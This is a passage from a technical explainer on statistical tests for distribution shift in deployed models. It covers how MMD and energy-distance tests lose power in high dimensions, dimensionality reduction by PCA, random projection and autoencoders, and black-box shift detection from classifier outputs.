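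| Dimensions | MMD² | Standard deviation when nothing has changed | Ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.0018 | 17 | over 99% |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.00057 | 6.3 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.00018 | 2.0 | 63% |
| 3,072 | 0.00012 | 0.00010 | 1.2 | 31% |

In 3,072 dimensions, the team would need windows of about 250 images to reach 80% power. The change in one coordinate's variance is 0.0000003, hundreds of times smaller than the chance variation, so a test would miss it with windows of any practical size.

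The data still contain evidence of the shift. If the team knew which coordinate had moved, it could compare that coordinate's two averages, which would differ by more than nine standard errors. Even without knowing, it could run a KS test on every coordinate with the Bonferroni correction. A shift of one standard deviation separates the cumulative distributions by up to 0.38, and the corrected threshold is only 0.254, so the tests would raise an alarm for over 99% of windows.

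That advantage disappears if the shift has the same length but is spread evenly over all 3,072 coordinates. Each coordinate then moves by 0.018 standard deviations, which is far too little for a KS test to detect. The power of MMD stays at 31%, because for these distributions it depends only on the length of the shift, not its direction.

### Why distances concentrate

The squared distance between two inputs is a sum of d terms, one per coordinate. If the coordinates are independent, the mean of this sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only in proportion to √d. For standard normal coordinates, the distance between two random inputs is about 4.4 in 10 dimensions and 78.4 in 3,072 dimensions, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 in both cases. The standard deviation therefore falls from 23% of the distance to 1.3%, so all pairs of inputs are almost equally far apart.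 In 3,072 dimensions, a shift of one standard deviation in one coordinate raises the typical distance between inputs from different samples by only 0.006.

Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, work out what this does to energy distance. They write each distance as its typical value plus a relative deviation, which is of order 1/√d if the coordinates depend on each other only weakly. Over such a narrow range the square root is nearly a straight line, so averaging distances is almost the same as averaging squared distances and then taking the root. As d grows, the energy distance approaches

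2τ(P, Q) − τ(P, P) − τ(Q, Q),

where each τ is the root of the average squared distance:

- τ(P, P)² = 2 × total variance of P
- τ(Q, Q)² = 2 × total variance of Q
- τ(P, Q)² = total variance of P + total variance of Q + ‖difference in means‖².

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates, or the trace of the covariance matrix. The expression is zero if and only if P and Q have the same means and the same total variance. In that case the three τ values are equal, however much the distributions differ in other ways.

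The approximation is already good in moderate dimensions. Chakraborty and Zhang compared a standard normal distribution with one whose coordinates have twice the variance. In 20 to 100 dimensions, the energy distance was 98% to 100% of the approximate value.

### Shifts that leave means and total variance alone

Zhu and Shao (2019), in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension*, prove a similar result for the permutation tests themselves. The result covers energy distance and MMD with Gaussian and Laplace kernels, which all depend on the data only through straight-line distances between points. It applies when d grows while the sample sizes stay fixed or grow much more slowly.

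The tests' power approaches 1 if either the squared difference in means or the difference in variance, averaged over coordinates, does not shrink to zero. If the sums of these differences are small compared with √(d/(nm)), the tests lose much of their power. As the samples grow, they then raise an alarm no more often than their significance level allows, so they do no better than a test that ignores the data.

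The variance condition concerns the total variance, so increases in some pixels can cancel decreases in others. If a new sensor is noisier in the upper half of the picture and less noisy in the lower half by the same amount, the total is unchanged. Every pixel's distribution has changed, but in this setting the distance tests would have little to detect.

Their simulations used samples of 70 and 30 points, mostly in 500 dimensions. In one, P had standard normal coordinates, and Q replaced a share of them with coordinates that were −1 or 1 with equal probability, which have the same mean and variance. Although the distributions of those coordinates were very different, the energy distance and MMD tests gained no power as the share grew.

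In another simulation, each coordinate was 0 or 1 with equal probability, and under Q the coordinates came in pairs with identical values. MMD easily detected this kind of change in the two-feature example of the previous section, but in high dimensions the tests lost most of their power. When Q instead grouped the coordinates in threes, so that any two in a group were independent but together determined the third, none of the tests did better than chance.

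Replacing the straight-line distance with the sum of absolute differences between coordinates helps in some of these cases. The energy distance then equals the sum of each coordinate's energy distance, so it responds to any change in the distribution of a single coordinate. In the simulation with coin flips between −1 and 1, this version was the only one whose power grew with the number of changed coordinates. It also had the highest power on two real datasets, electricity use by kettles and microwaves and earthquake recordings. On a third, spectra of fruit purees, all the tests had high power.

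This version ignores changes in how coordinates vary together, and it is exactly zero in the two-feature example. As a compromise, Chakraborty and Zhang divide the coordinates into small groups, add up the distances within the groups and take the square root. In high dimensions, the resulting test compares the joint distribution of each group. The team has to choose the groups, and Chakraborty and Zhang leave open how to choose them well.

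### Sample size relative to dimension

These results assume that d far exceeds the sample sizes. Gao and Shao don't fix the relation between the two. They divide the MMD estimate by an estimate of its standard deviation and prove that, when nothing has changed, the result approaches a standard normal distribution as d and the sample sizes grow.

In a fixed dimension, the same statistic follows the weighted sum of chi-squared variables described in the previous section. When the inputs have many weakly dependent coordinates, the sum has many terms with small weights and is approximately normal. If there are N inputs in total and each of the d coordinates depends only on those within α positions of it, the error of the normal approximation is at most a constant times (1/N + α/d)^(1/5). High dimension therefore makes the threshold easier to set, even where it reduces power. In simulations with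 only 25 inputs per sample and 50 or 100 coordinates, the test used the normal approximation instead of shuffling and gave false alarms 5.5% to 7.1% of the time at a nominal level of 5%.

Their power results show how the detectable shifts depend on the dimension. The right-hand column gives conditions under which power approaches 1 when each coordinate depends on only a fixed number of neighbours.

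| Main difference between P and Q | How fast d may grow |
|---|---|
| Squared difference in means or difference in total variance proportional to d | At any rate |
| Both differences proportional to √d | More slowly than N |
| Equal means, different covariances | More slowly than a power of N between 1/3 and 1 |
| Equal means and covariances, different third or fourth moments | More slowly than a power of N between 1/5 and 1/3 |

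Third and fourth moments describe features such as skewness and heavy tails. The theorems give rates rather than cut-offs, but to give a sense of scale, raising the running example's N = 1,100 to powers between 1/5 and 1/3 gives about 4 to 10 dimensions. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the Gaussian example above, a shift in one coordinate stays detectable as long as √d grows more slowly than N.

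For some shifts in covariance, Zhu and Shao prove that MMD has no useful power when the dimension d grows faster than the sample sizes, and Gao and Shao prove that its power approaches 1 when the sample sizes grow faster than d. Reducing the data to a few dimensions moves a window test towards the second case, provided that the reduction preserves the shift.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

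Unlike the coordinates considered so far, the pixels in a photograph do not each contribute variation of their own. As an extreme case, suppose each image is uniformly grey and the images differ only in their brightness b. All d pixels of an image then equal b, and the distance between two images is √d × |b − b′|. The median bandwidth also grows by a factor of √d, so the factor cancels. The kernel values, and therefore the power, are the same for 10 pixels as for 3,072. Distances do not concentrate, and MMD can detect a change in the shape of the brightness distribution even if its mean and variance stay the same.

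The images in this example lie on a line inside the 3,072-dimensional space. More generally, data may lie on or near a curved surface, called a manifold, whose number of directions at each point is the intrinsic dimension, r. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that the power of a kernel test then depends on r and not on the number of pixels. They measure the shift by Δ, the squared difference between the densities of P and Q, integrated over the surface. The test detects it with high probability once Δ exceeds a constant times

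N^(−2β / (r + 4β)),

where β, at most 2, describes how smooth the densities are. The reason is that a kernel with a small bandwidth compares each image only with its near neighbours. How many neighbours an image has depends on how the surface spreads out, not on how many pixels describe each point of it.

The theorem is consistent with the calculation for Gaussians, because independent normal coordinates vary in all d directions and so have intrinsic dimension d. Even when the intrinsic dimension is low, detecting a small shift can take many images. By this rate with β = 2, detecting a Δ half as large takes about 5 times as many images if r = 1, 23 times as many if r = 10, and over 700 times as many if r = 30. Cheng and Xie suspect that the full MMD statistic does better than their proof shows, but even the rate they conjecture worsens as r grows.

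They tested the prediction on copies of a handwritten 8 rotated by between 0 and 90 degrees. Only the angle varied, so all the images lay on a single curve, and the two samples had different distributions of the angle. Enlarging the images from 10 × 10 to 40 × 40 pixels raised the dimension from 100 to 1,600, but power did not decline.

The bandwidth did matter, though. The best bandwidth, divided by √d to express it per pixel, was 20 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, while the median rule gave about 70. According to the theory, the bandwidth should also shrink as the sample size grows, but the median distance stays roughly constant.

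Real images also contain noise, which pushes them off the surface in every direction. The theorem still holds if the noise in each pixel is at most comparable to the bandwidth per pixel. When Cheng and Xie added noise with a standard deviation of 20 to the rotated digits, the test's power barely changed for most bandwidths. It fell only at the smallest bandwidth, 5 per pixel, to below the power of the median rule.

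### Which assumptions images and text meet

The negative results assume that coordinates depend only weakly on each other. Photographs fit this assumption badly, because neighbouring pixels are similar and a change in lighting affects the whole frame. Even for independent pixels, Zhu and Shao's conditions for growing samples require n × m to be much smaller than d, but in the running example n × m is 100,000 and d is 3,072. Their theorem therefore does not show that MMD on raw photographs detects only means and total variance.

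A team can partly check this by computing the distances between pairs of images in its reference sample. Independent normal coordinates would give distances with a standard deviation of 1.3% of their mean, so a much larger value shows that the distances are less concentrated than that. The intrinsic dimension may still be high, because a few directions that vary strongly, such as overall brightness, can spread the distances widely while thousands of other directions still add noise.

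The positive result assumes a smooth surface with the same dimension throughout, smooth densities on it and limited noise. Photographs probably meet these conditions only in part. Cheng and Xie say that the exact assumptions fail even for MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, because the ten digits may form ten separate surfaces of different dimensions. They still ran the test on two samples of about 6,000 digits, with 2.5% of the second drawn from a narrow group of similar 1s. A bandwidth of 25 per pixel separated the samples more clearly than the median rule's bandwidth of 93. This was one pair of samples, so it shows that a local kernel can help on such data but not how often it does. Photographs of cats and trucks vary in pose, background and lighting as well as shape, so their intrinsic dimension is presumably much higher than that of digits.

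Raw text meets neither set of assumptions, because a sentence is a sequence of symbols with no coordinates until software assigns some. Word counts can serve as coordinates, but the counts of words on the same topic rise and fall together. Most words are so rare that their counts are nearly always zero, while Chakraborty and Zhang require every coordinate to vary by at least some fixed amount. Embeddings, the feature vectors that a neural network computes from its inputs, can also serve as coordinates. Cheng and Xie name such features as a natural case for the low-dimensional assumption, though their experiments cover only images. Both the intrinsic dimension of the embeddings and the shifts that remain visible in them depend on the network.

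## General-purpose compressions and what they lose

To test in fewer dimensions, a team needs a way to reduce the 3,072 numbers in a photograph to perhaps 32. The simplest choice is a general-purpose compression, which the team fixes before the window arrives and doesn't design for any particular shift.

A permutation test keeps its level under any such map, but it can't detect a shift that leaves the distribution of the reduced inputs unchanged. Suppose the map replaces each photograph with its average brightness, and someone remounts the camera upside down. This flips every photograph without changing its average brightness, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm for at most 5% of windows, whatever their size.

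Rabanser and colleagues speculate that shifts which leave the reduced distribution exactly unchanged are exceedingly rare unless someone constructs them. They may be right, but a test on a window of 100 images can also miss a shift that changes that distribution only slightly.

### How losing information can raise power

No map can increase the KL divergence between two distributions, so reducing the dimension never improves the best possible test. It can improve practical tests, because they fall far short of the best possible one in high dimensions. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, explain that reducing the dimension removes accumulated variance but also tends to bring the two distributions closer together.

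The previous section's Gaussian example, in which one of 3,072 independent coordinates shifts by one standard deviation, shows both effects. The table gives the approximate power of MMD at the same sample sizes.

| Input to the test | Squared shift kept | MMD² divided by its chance variation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 coordinates | 1 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 32 coordinates, including the one that moved | 1 | 11 | over 99% |
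| 32 random directions | 0.01 | 0.12 | 6% |
| 32 coordinates that did not move | 0 | 0 | 5% |

With k independent coordinates of equal variance, the ratio in the third column is roughly proportional to the squared shift kept, divided by √k. Reducing 3,072 coordinates to 32 makes √k about ten times smaller, so the reduction raises power if it keeps more than about a tenth of the squared shift and lowers power if it keeps less.

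### Principal components

In principal component analysis (PCA), the first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of largest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. To apply PCA, the team subtracts the average training image from each photograph and takes the inner product of the result with each of the first k components. These k scores are the input to the test.

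PCA is popular partly because it takes little computation. *CHASM* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in data streams, prefers PCA to random projection or a small trained network, on the grounds that it needs no separate training and works well across types of data. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiments, 32 components explained roughly 80% of the variance of CIFAR-10.

However, the retained components can explain most of the variance and still miss a shift. For example, two neighbouring pixels might each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The first component is their sum divided by √2, with variance 1.9, and the second is their difference divided by √2, with variance 0.1. Keeping only the first retains 95% of the variance. The table shows how far three shifts move each component, in standard deviations of that component.

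| Shift in the two means | First component (kept) | Second component (discarded) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pixels rise by 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 |
| One pixel rises by 1 | 0.51 | 2.24 |
| One rises by 0.5, the other falls by 0.5 | 0 | 2.24 |

The shift in the last row lies entirely along the discarded direction, so it can't be detected after the reduction, whatever the window size. In the middle row, the retained component accounts for 95% of the variance but only 5% of the squared separation between the distributions. The same thing could happen with photographs if a faulty sensor slightly brightened every other pixel and darkened the rest. The leading components of photographs are mostly smooth patterns, so a fine checkerboard would barely affect their scores.

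Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, analyzed the case of two normally distributed variables. The low-variance component is more sensitive if only one mean changes, only one variance increases, or the correlation weakens. The high-variance component is more sensitive if both means move equally in the direction of the correlation, and usually if only one variance decreases. The components are equally sensitive if both variances change by the same factor.

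Tveten also simulated changes in 20 and 100 dimensions, and on average the components with the least variance were the most sensitive to them. The results varied widely with the change and with the correlations between dimensions. Tveten drew these correlations at random, so they may not resemble those between pixels. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) makes the related point that the information needed to classify an input may lie entirely in directions of negligible variance.

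Testing only the low-variance components is not a simple remedy because, with 1,000 training images, at least 2,073 of the 3,072 directions have a sample variance of exactly zero, so the team cannot rank them. A simpler safeguard is to add to the 32 scores the squared distance between the photograph and its reconstruction from those scores. In the two-pixel example, this squared distance averages 0.1 before the shift and 0.6 after either of the last two shifts. The team could use it to detect a change outside the retained components, but not to locate that change.

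### Random projection

A random projection needs no fitting. The team draws a matrix with 3,072 rows and k columns, and multiplies every photograph by it. In scikit-learn's *Random Projection*, part of the documentation of a widely used Python library, the sparse version draws each entry independently:

- +√(s/k) with probability 1/(2s)
- 0 with probability 1 − 1/s
- −√(s/k) with probability 1/(2s)

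By default, scikit-learn sets the expected share of nonzero entries, 1/s, to 1/√d. For d = 3,072, s is therefore about 55, and each of the 32 projected values combines about 55 of the original numbers. (Rabanser and colleagues use this rule but print s as 1/√d instead of √d, which would make one of the probabilities negative.)

This scaling preserves the squared length of a vector on average, but it also enlarges the noise, so a shift becomes smaller relative to the noise. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, each projected value has variance 3,072/32 = 96. A mean shift of length 1 still has length 1 after the projection, on average, while the standard deviation of each value grows from 1 to 9.8.

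The loss is easier to see without the rescaling. The squared length of the shift is the sum of its squared components along 3,072 perpendicular directions, so a random direction captures 1/3,072 of it on average. Thirty-two random directions therefore keep about 1%, while the noise in each direction stays the same. That is well below the tenth needed for MMD to gain power, and power falls from 31% to 6%.

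Sparse projections can also miss a shift that affects only one of the 3,072 numbers. There is about a 56% chance that none of the 32 projected values depends on that number. In that case, no test on the projected values can detect the shift for as long as the team uses the same matrix.

A dense Gaussian projection, in which every entry is drawn from a normal distribution, avoids this. *Mixed Gaussian Projections for Two-Sample Testing of Functional Data* (Najman and Svarc, 2026) builds on a theorem that if P and Q differ and the moments of P do not grow too fast, their projections onto a single random Gaussian direction also differ, with probability 1. The theorem does not give the size of that difference, and Najman and Svarc show that the power of their test depends on its average size over the directions drawn.

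### When random projection helps

Random directions can still help if most of the variance lies in a few directions. Suppose ten directions have variance 1, the other 3,062 have variance 0.0001, and the mean moves by a distance of 1 in a random direction. Each of 32 projected values contains noise from all ten high-variance directions, but 22 independent combinations of these values cancel that noise. These combinations keep only about 0.7% of the squared shift, but their remaining noise is so small that the means still differ by about eight standard deviations.

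To benefit, the test has to give those combinations more weight. Hotelling's T² test, a classical comparison of two means, does this through the inverse of the covariance matrix S, estimated from both samples:

T² = (n·m/(n + m)) × (difference in means)ᵀ S⁻¹ (difference in means).

The inverse exists only if the number of dimensions is at most n + m − 2. That limit is 1,098 in the running example, so the team cannot compute T² from the 3,072 raw values. Lopes and colleagues avoid this problem by multiplying both samples by the same random Gaussian matrix to reduce their dimension, then applying Hotelling's test to the result. The test's threshold is exact for normal data with equal covariances.

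They compare their method with a test that uses the plain distance between the means, without S. Their condition involves the effective dimension,

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

where the variances are those along the principal components. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and d if the variance is equal in all directions. For a shift in a random direction, the projected test is more powerful in large samples if n + m − 2 exceeds the effective dimension times a constant. With half as many projected dimensions as n + m − 2, that constant is about 36 in the running example, so the guarantee covers effective dimensions up to about 30.

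Since 32 components capture 80% of the variance, the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is at most about 50. That bound alone does not establish the condition, but Lopes and colleagues consider their constant conservative, and a constant of about 1.5 would have matched their simulations.

Those simulations drew 50 points from each distribution in 200 dimensions and projected them to 49. The effective dimension ranged from 25 to 54. The projected test had the best trade-off between power and false alarms of the tests compared, including MMD, when the variables were correlated, but a test that scales each variable by its own variance did better when they were independent. Pixels are strongly correlated, which favours the projected test, but it uses Hotelling's test, which detects only changes in the mean.

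The result does not apply to random projection followed by MMD. A wide-kernel MMD test roughly compares means without the weights in S⁻¹. For a mean shift in a random direction, projection reduces the test's ratio of signal to chance variation by a factor of about √(1 + effective dimension/k). With k = 32, the factor is about 1.6 for an effective dimension of 50 and 9.8 for 3,072. Concentrated variance makes this loss smaller, but projection still does not improve the ratio.

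Power also depends on which random matrix is drawn. *Random Projection Tests via Cauchy Combination for Two-Sample Mean* (2026) reduces this dependence by combining evidence from several projections into one test. A team that drew new matrices until one triggered an alarm would raise its false alarm rate.

### Trained and untrained autoencoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder maps an image to a short list of numbers, called a code, and the decoder produces an approximation of the image from the code. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. For monitoring, the team keeps the encoder and tests the codes for shift. Rabanser and colleagues used an encoder with three convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, and one fully connected layer. Each code had 32 numbers.

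If the encoder and decoder are both linear, the autoencoder minimises the same loss as PCA, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. It therefore finds the same subspace and loses the same information. Nonlinear networks can compress further. Images of a digit that differ only in rotation lie on a curve, so a nonlinear encoder could in principle describe each image by its angle alone, whereas PCA needs several components. But the training loss is still squared pixel error, which rises very little if the encoder drops a faint pattern.

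The loss also doesn't determine the scale of the code. If the encoder multiplied one of its 32 numbers by 100 and the decoder divided it by 100, the reconstruction would be the same. KS tests would also give the same result, but the scaled number would dominate an MMD test with a single bandwidth. Dividing each number by its standard deviation on the training images prevents this.

An untrained autoencoder is an encoder with random weights, which the team draws once and keeps fixed. It acts as a nonlinear random projection whose filters respond to small patches of the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives some indication of what such features retain. It took 16 features per image from a small network and used them to arrange pictures of cats and cars on a plane. A picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class about 62% of the time before training and 78% after, while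 guessing between two equally common classes would give 50%. The random features carried some information about class, but much less than the trained ones. The result might differ for shifts in something other than class.

### Which images to fit the reduction on

PCA and trained autoencoders have to be fitted to data, unlike random projections and untrained encoders. Using the 1,000 reference images both to fit the reduction and to run the test can produce false alarms. PCA picks directions in which those images vary a lot, partly by chance, so new images from the same distribution tend to vary less in those directions.

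Lee, Zou and Wright (2010) prove this in three steps in *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings*. Let e be the direction with the largest variance in the whole distribution, and u the first principal component computed from the sample.

1. By construction, the fitted images have at least as large an average squared score along u as along e.
2. A new image is independent of u, and no direction has a larger variance than e. Its average squared score along u is therefore at most that along e.
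3. Fitted and new images have the same average squared score along e. Along u, new images are therefore less spread out than fitted ones, or at best equally spread.

They also calculate the size of the effect when a few components have large variances and all other directions have variance 1. For a component with variance λ, the spread of new scores divided by the spread of fitted scores approaches

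(λ − 1) / (λ + γ − 1),

where γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitted images. The formula applies if λ exceeds 1 + √γ. With 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 images, the ratio is 0.97 for λ = 100, 0.75 for λ = 10 and 0.49 for λ = 4.

In the last case, if the scores are normal, the cumulative distributions of the fitted and new scores differ by up to 0.16. A single KS test rejects at a gap of only 0.142, so it would raise a false alarm for most windows of 100. The leading components of photographs have variances far above the background, so the false alarms are likely to come from later components. *Adjusting systematic bias in high dimensional principal component scores* (2017) also finds that fitted scores are stretched and new ones shrunk when the number of images is fixed and the number of dimensions grows.

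Shuffling the finished scores does not correct this, because the images used for fitting and the new images are no longer exchangeable. A team can avoid the problem in three ways.

The team fits the reduction on one set of images and uses another as the reference sample. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, the documentation of a monitoring library, recommends this for every trained preprocessing step, and Rabanser and colleagues did it too. The original training images are usually available for fitting, so the team often doesn't have to divide its reference sample. A team with only 1,000 images could fit on 500 and use the other 500 as the reference sample. The gap needed for a KS alarm would rise only from 0.142 to 0.149, although the fitted directions would be less accurate.

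**Refitting the reduction in every shuffle** keeps the test's false-positive rate at or below the chosen level, because the real split and the shuffled ones go through the same procedure. The team shuffles the raw images, fits the reduction on the 1,000 assigned to the reference sample, and recomputes the statistic. With 999 shuffles plus the real split, this takes 1,000 fits, which is impractical for most autoencoders.

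The team fits the reduction once, on the pooled set of 1,100 images, without using the labels that show which sample each image came from. Shuffling the labels wouldn't change the fit, so the team doesn't need to repeat it for each shuffle. Najman and Svarc prove that the permutation test stays valid as long as settings such as the number of components also don't depend on the labels.

Fitting PCA on the pooled data lets the window influence the components, but only a little when the window is small. If 100 of 1,100 images move by a distance c along some direction, the pooled variance in that direction rises by about 0.083c². PCA would retain a direction it had discarded only if this increase raised the direction's variance above that of the weakest component kept.

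Najman and Svarc compared pooled PCA with fixed families of random directions on simulated curves. Their test averages the KS statistic over many directions. One fixed family consists of localised patterns, another of waves, and the PCA family draws directions from the span of 15 components. The table shows the test's power at level 0.05, with 35 curves per sample in the first three rows and 60 in the last two.

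| Change in the curves | Localised patterns | Waves | PCA | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localised change in the mean | 93% | 53% | 73% | 86% |
| Wave added to the mean | 7% | 90% | 78% | 79% |
| Both | 68% | 86% | 84% | 91% |
| Less smooth curves | 56% | 53% | 88% | 77% |
| Larger amplitude | 21% | 23% | 21% | 23% |

A family that matched the change usually did best, and the wrong family could be nearly useless. Mixing the families gave somewhat less power when one of them matched well, but it avoided the worst failures.

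### How many dimensions to keep

Each extra dimension may preserve more of a shift, but it also adds noise or another test to correct for. For MMD on coordinates of equal variance, doubling k from 32 to 64 helps only if the squared shift kept rises by more than 41%. Extra dimensions hurt separate KS tests less, because the gap needed for an alarm grows slowly with k. For Hotelling's test, Lopes and colleagues recommend setting k to half of n + m − 2. More dimensions keep more of the shift but leave less data for estimating each entry of S, and under equal variances the two effects balance at one half. This choice was also close to the best of the five tried in a simulation with very unequal variances.

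A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 80% or 90%. That share doesn't show how much of the shift is kept, as the two-pixel example shows, and the rule can also keep many more components than the intrinsic dimension. In *How fine a change can moments see?* (2026), text embeddings with 384 values had an intrinsic dimension of about 8, but PCA needed 160 components to explain 90% of their variance. This is probably because the embeddings lie near a curved surface, which takes many straight directions to approximate. Keeping 8 components would discard part of the surface, while keeping 160 might leave too much noise for a small window.

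A more direct method is to simulate the shifts that matter. The team can darken or blur held-out photographs, or remove one class, and measure the test's power for k = 8, 16, 32 and 64 with windows of 100. It then fixes k before monitoring begins. To try all four values on every live window instead, it has to combine the results through their ranks, as with several MMD bandwidths.

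## Using the deployed model's own outputs

A deployed classifier is already trained to reduce each photograph to a few numbers that separate the classes, so a team can test those numbers for shift without fitting a separate dimensionality reduction. Lipton and colleagues call this black-box shift detection because the test needs only the classifier's outputs, not its internals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, describes one such monitor that tracks predicted probabilities for 14 diseases.

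### Why predicted classes shift when true classes do

Lipton and colleagues prove that under three assumptions, the proportions of predicted classes change exactly when the proportions of true classes change:

- The shift is a pure label shift, so each class looks the same as before.
- Every class in the window also occurred at training time.
- The confusion matrix M is invertible. Its entry M(i, j) is the share of class j images that the classifier assigns to class i.

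The proof is short.

1. The classifier is fixed, and images of class j look the same as before. The classifier therefore assigns the same share of them to class i, and M does not change.
2. The share of images predicted as class i is the sum over true classes j of M(i, j) × (share of class j). As vectors, predicted proportions = M × true proportions.
3. Subtracting the equation for training time from the equation for now gives: change in predicted proportions = M × change in true proportions.
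4. An invertible matrix maps only the zero vector to zero. The predicted proportions therefore stay the same only if the true proportions do.

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of negatives. If half of the inputs are positive, it flags 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55% of them. If positives rise to 70%, it flags 0.9 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 69%. The true proportion rises by 20 points but the predicted one rises by only 14, because each one-point change in the true proportion changes the predicted one by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points.

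A less accurate classifier shrinks the change further. The table gives the approximate power of a test comparing the two predicted shares at level 0.05, with 1,000 reference inputs and a window of 100.

| Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Predicted positives, before and after | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 50%, 70% | 98% |
| 90% | 20% | 55%, 69% | 78% |
| 60% | 40% | 50%, 54% | 12% |
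| 50% | 50% | 50%, 50% | 5% |

In the last row the matrix is not invertible, and no window is large enough to reveal the shift from predicted classes.

Lipton and colleagues also found that the test's power depended on the classifier's accuracy when they removed some of the 5s from one of two sets of handwritten digits. Training the classifier for five passes over the data instead of one gave the test much more power. With half of the 5s removed, a KS test on the classifier's output had more power than a kernel test on the raw images, and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels.

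### Checking the confusion matrix

The team can estimate M from labelled images that it kept out of training. Lipton and colleagues say that M is typically invertible if the classifier predicts each class more often for images of that class than for images of any other. With four or more classes, that condition doesn't guarantee that M is invertible. Suppose a classifier labels a cat "cat" 40% of the time, "dog" 10%, "car" 25% and "truck" 25%, and follows the same pattern for the other classes, with 40% for the correct label, 10% for the other animal or vehicle, and 25% for each remaining label. A stream of half cats and half dogs then produces 25% of each prediction, and so does a stream of half cars and half trucks, so a switch from one stream to the other wouldn't change the predicted proportions.

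Accuracy above 50% on every class rules this out, because each diagonal entry of M is then larger than the sum of the other entries in its column, which guarantees that M is invertible. An invertible matrix can still shrink some changes almost to nothing, so Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing classifiers by the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix, which measures the worst-case shrinkage.

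The same equation also gives an estimate of the new class proportions. In the two-class example, the estimated share of positives is (69% − 20%) / 0.7 = 70%. Dividing by 0.7 enlarges the sampling error, so with 100 inputs the estimate is typically off by about 7 percentage points.

### When the shift is not a label shift

A test on predictions keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level without any of the three assumptions, because the distribution of predictions can't change if the distribution of inputs hasn't. An alarm is therefore evidence of some change in the inputs, but not necessarily in the class proportions. For example, darker camera images could lead the classifier to predict "truck" more often even if the share of trucks stays the same.

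Two changes can also cancel. In the example above, suppose positives rise from 50% to 70% while a worn sensor lowers the detection rate from 90% to 70%. The classifier then flags 0.7 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 55% of the inputs, the same share as before. A test on predicted classes therefore has no power to detect the shift, even though the classifier now misses more than four times as many positives.

Lipton and colleagues propose a check on the label-shift assumption. They weight each labelled reference image by the estimated change in its class's share, then compare the weighted reference sample with the window using a kernel. If only the class proportions have changed, the remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error.

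### Predicted classes, softmax outputs and embeddings

A neural classifier produces its answer in stages. In the running example, suppose its layers first turn the 3,072 input values into an embedding of 512 features. The final layer computes ten scores from these, one per class, each a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function turns scores z into probabilities:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)).

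The predicted class is the one with the highest probability. A team can test the data at any of these stages, but each stage discards information that later stages cannot recover.

| Reduction | Size | What it keeps | A change that leaves it the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | 1 label | How often the classifier chooses each class | Confidence falls but the top class stays the same |
| Softmax outputs | 10 probabilities | How the classifier divides its confidence | All ten scores fall by the same amount |
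| Embedding | 512 features | Whatever the last hidden layer represents | Details that earlier layers have discarded |

The predicted class leaves out the classifier's confidence. If the classifier still recognises every blurred truck, but with a probability of 70% instead of 99%, the softmax outputs change for every truck while the class counts stay the same, so a chi-squared test on the counts cannot detect the blurring.

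Softmax outputs also help when the classifier never predicts a rare class. For example, a classifier might assign an average pneumonia probability of 5% to patients who have the disease and 0.1% to everyone else, and never more than 50% to anyone. It would predict "healthy" for every patient, but its average pneumonia probability would still rise with the prevalence of the disease. Lipton and colleagues note that their derivation extends to such soft outputs.

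Softmax outputs depend only on differences between scores, so scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 3, 0 and −1. With ten classes there are nine independent differences, so at least 503 of the 512 directions in the embedding have no effect on the probabilities. Images of an unfamiliar object could move the embeddings a long way in those directions without changing any softmax output. Some monitors keep part of the lost information by tracking an energy score, which is based on the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores and changes when all the scores fall together.

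An embedding retains more information, but some changes in the input still don't show up in it. Many image networks average each feature over all positions just before the final layer, which removes most information about where an object is in the image. If training made the network insensitive to left-right flips, mirroring the camera image may leave the embeddings nearly unchanged.

A team can also reduce the softmax outputs to one number. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* lists the highest probability and the entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Neither identifies the class, so if ships replace cats and the classifier's predictions are equally confident for both, neither number's distribution changes.

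The choice of reduction affects the choice of test. A confident classifier's softmax outputs lie close to 0 or 1. If many truck probabilities fall from 0.999 to 0.99, the KS statistic can be large, because it depends only on the order of the values. MMD with a typical bandwidth hardly responds, because the two outputs are only about 0.01 apart, compared with 1.4 for confident predictions of different classes. For embeddings, running a KS test on each of the 512 dimensions requires a correction for multiple testing, and MMD is subject to the effects of dimension described earlier.

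*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) concentrates on tests of softmax outputs and on MMD with image features because these tests do not require another model for each window. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses both kinds of test, applying a KS test to a classifier's scores and MMD to its embeddings over a sliding window of recent inputs.

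### Fréchet distance on embeddings

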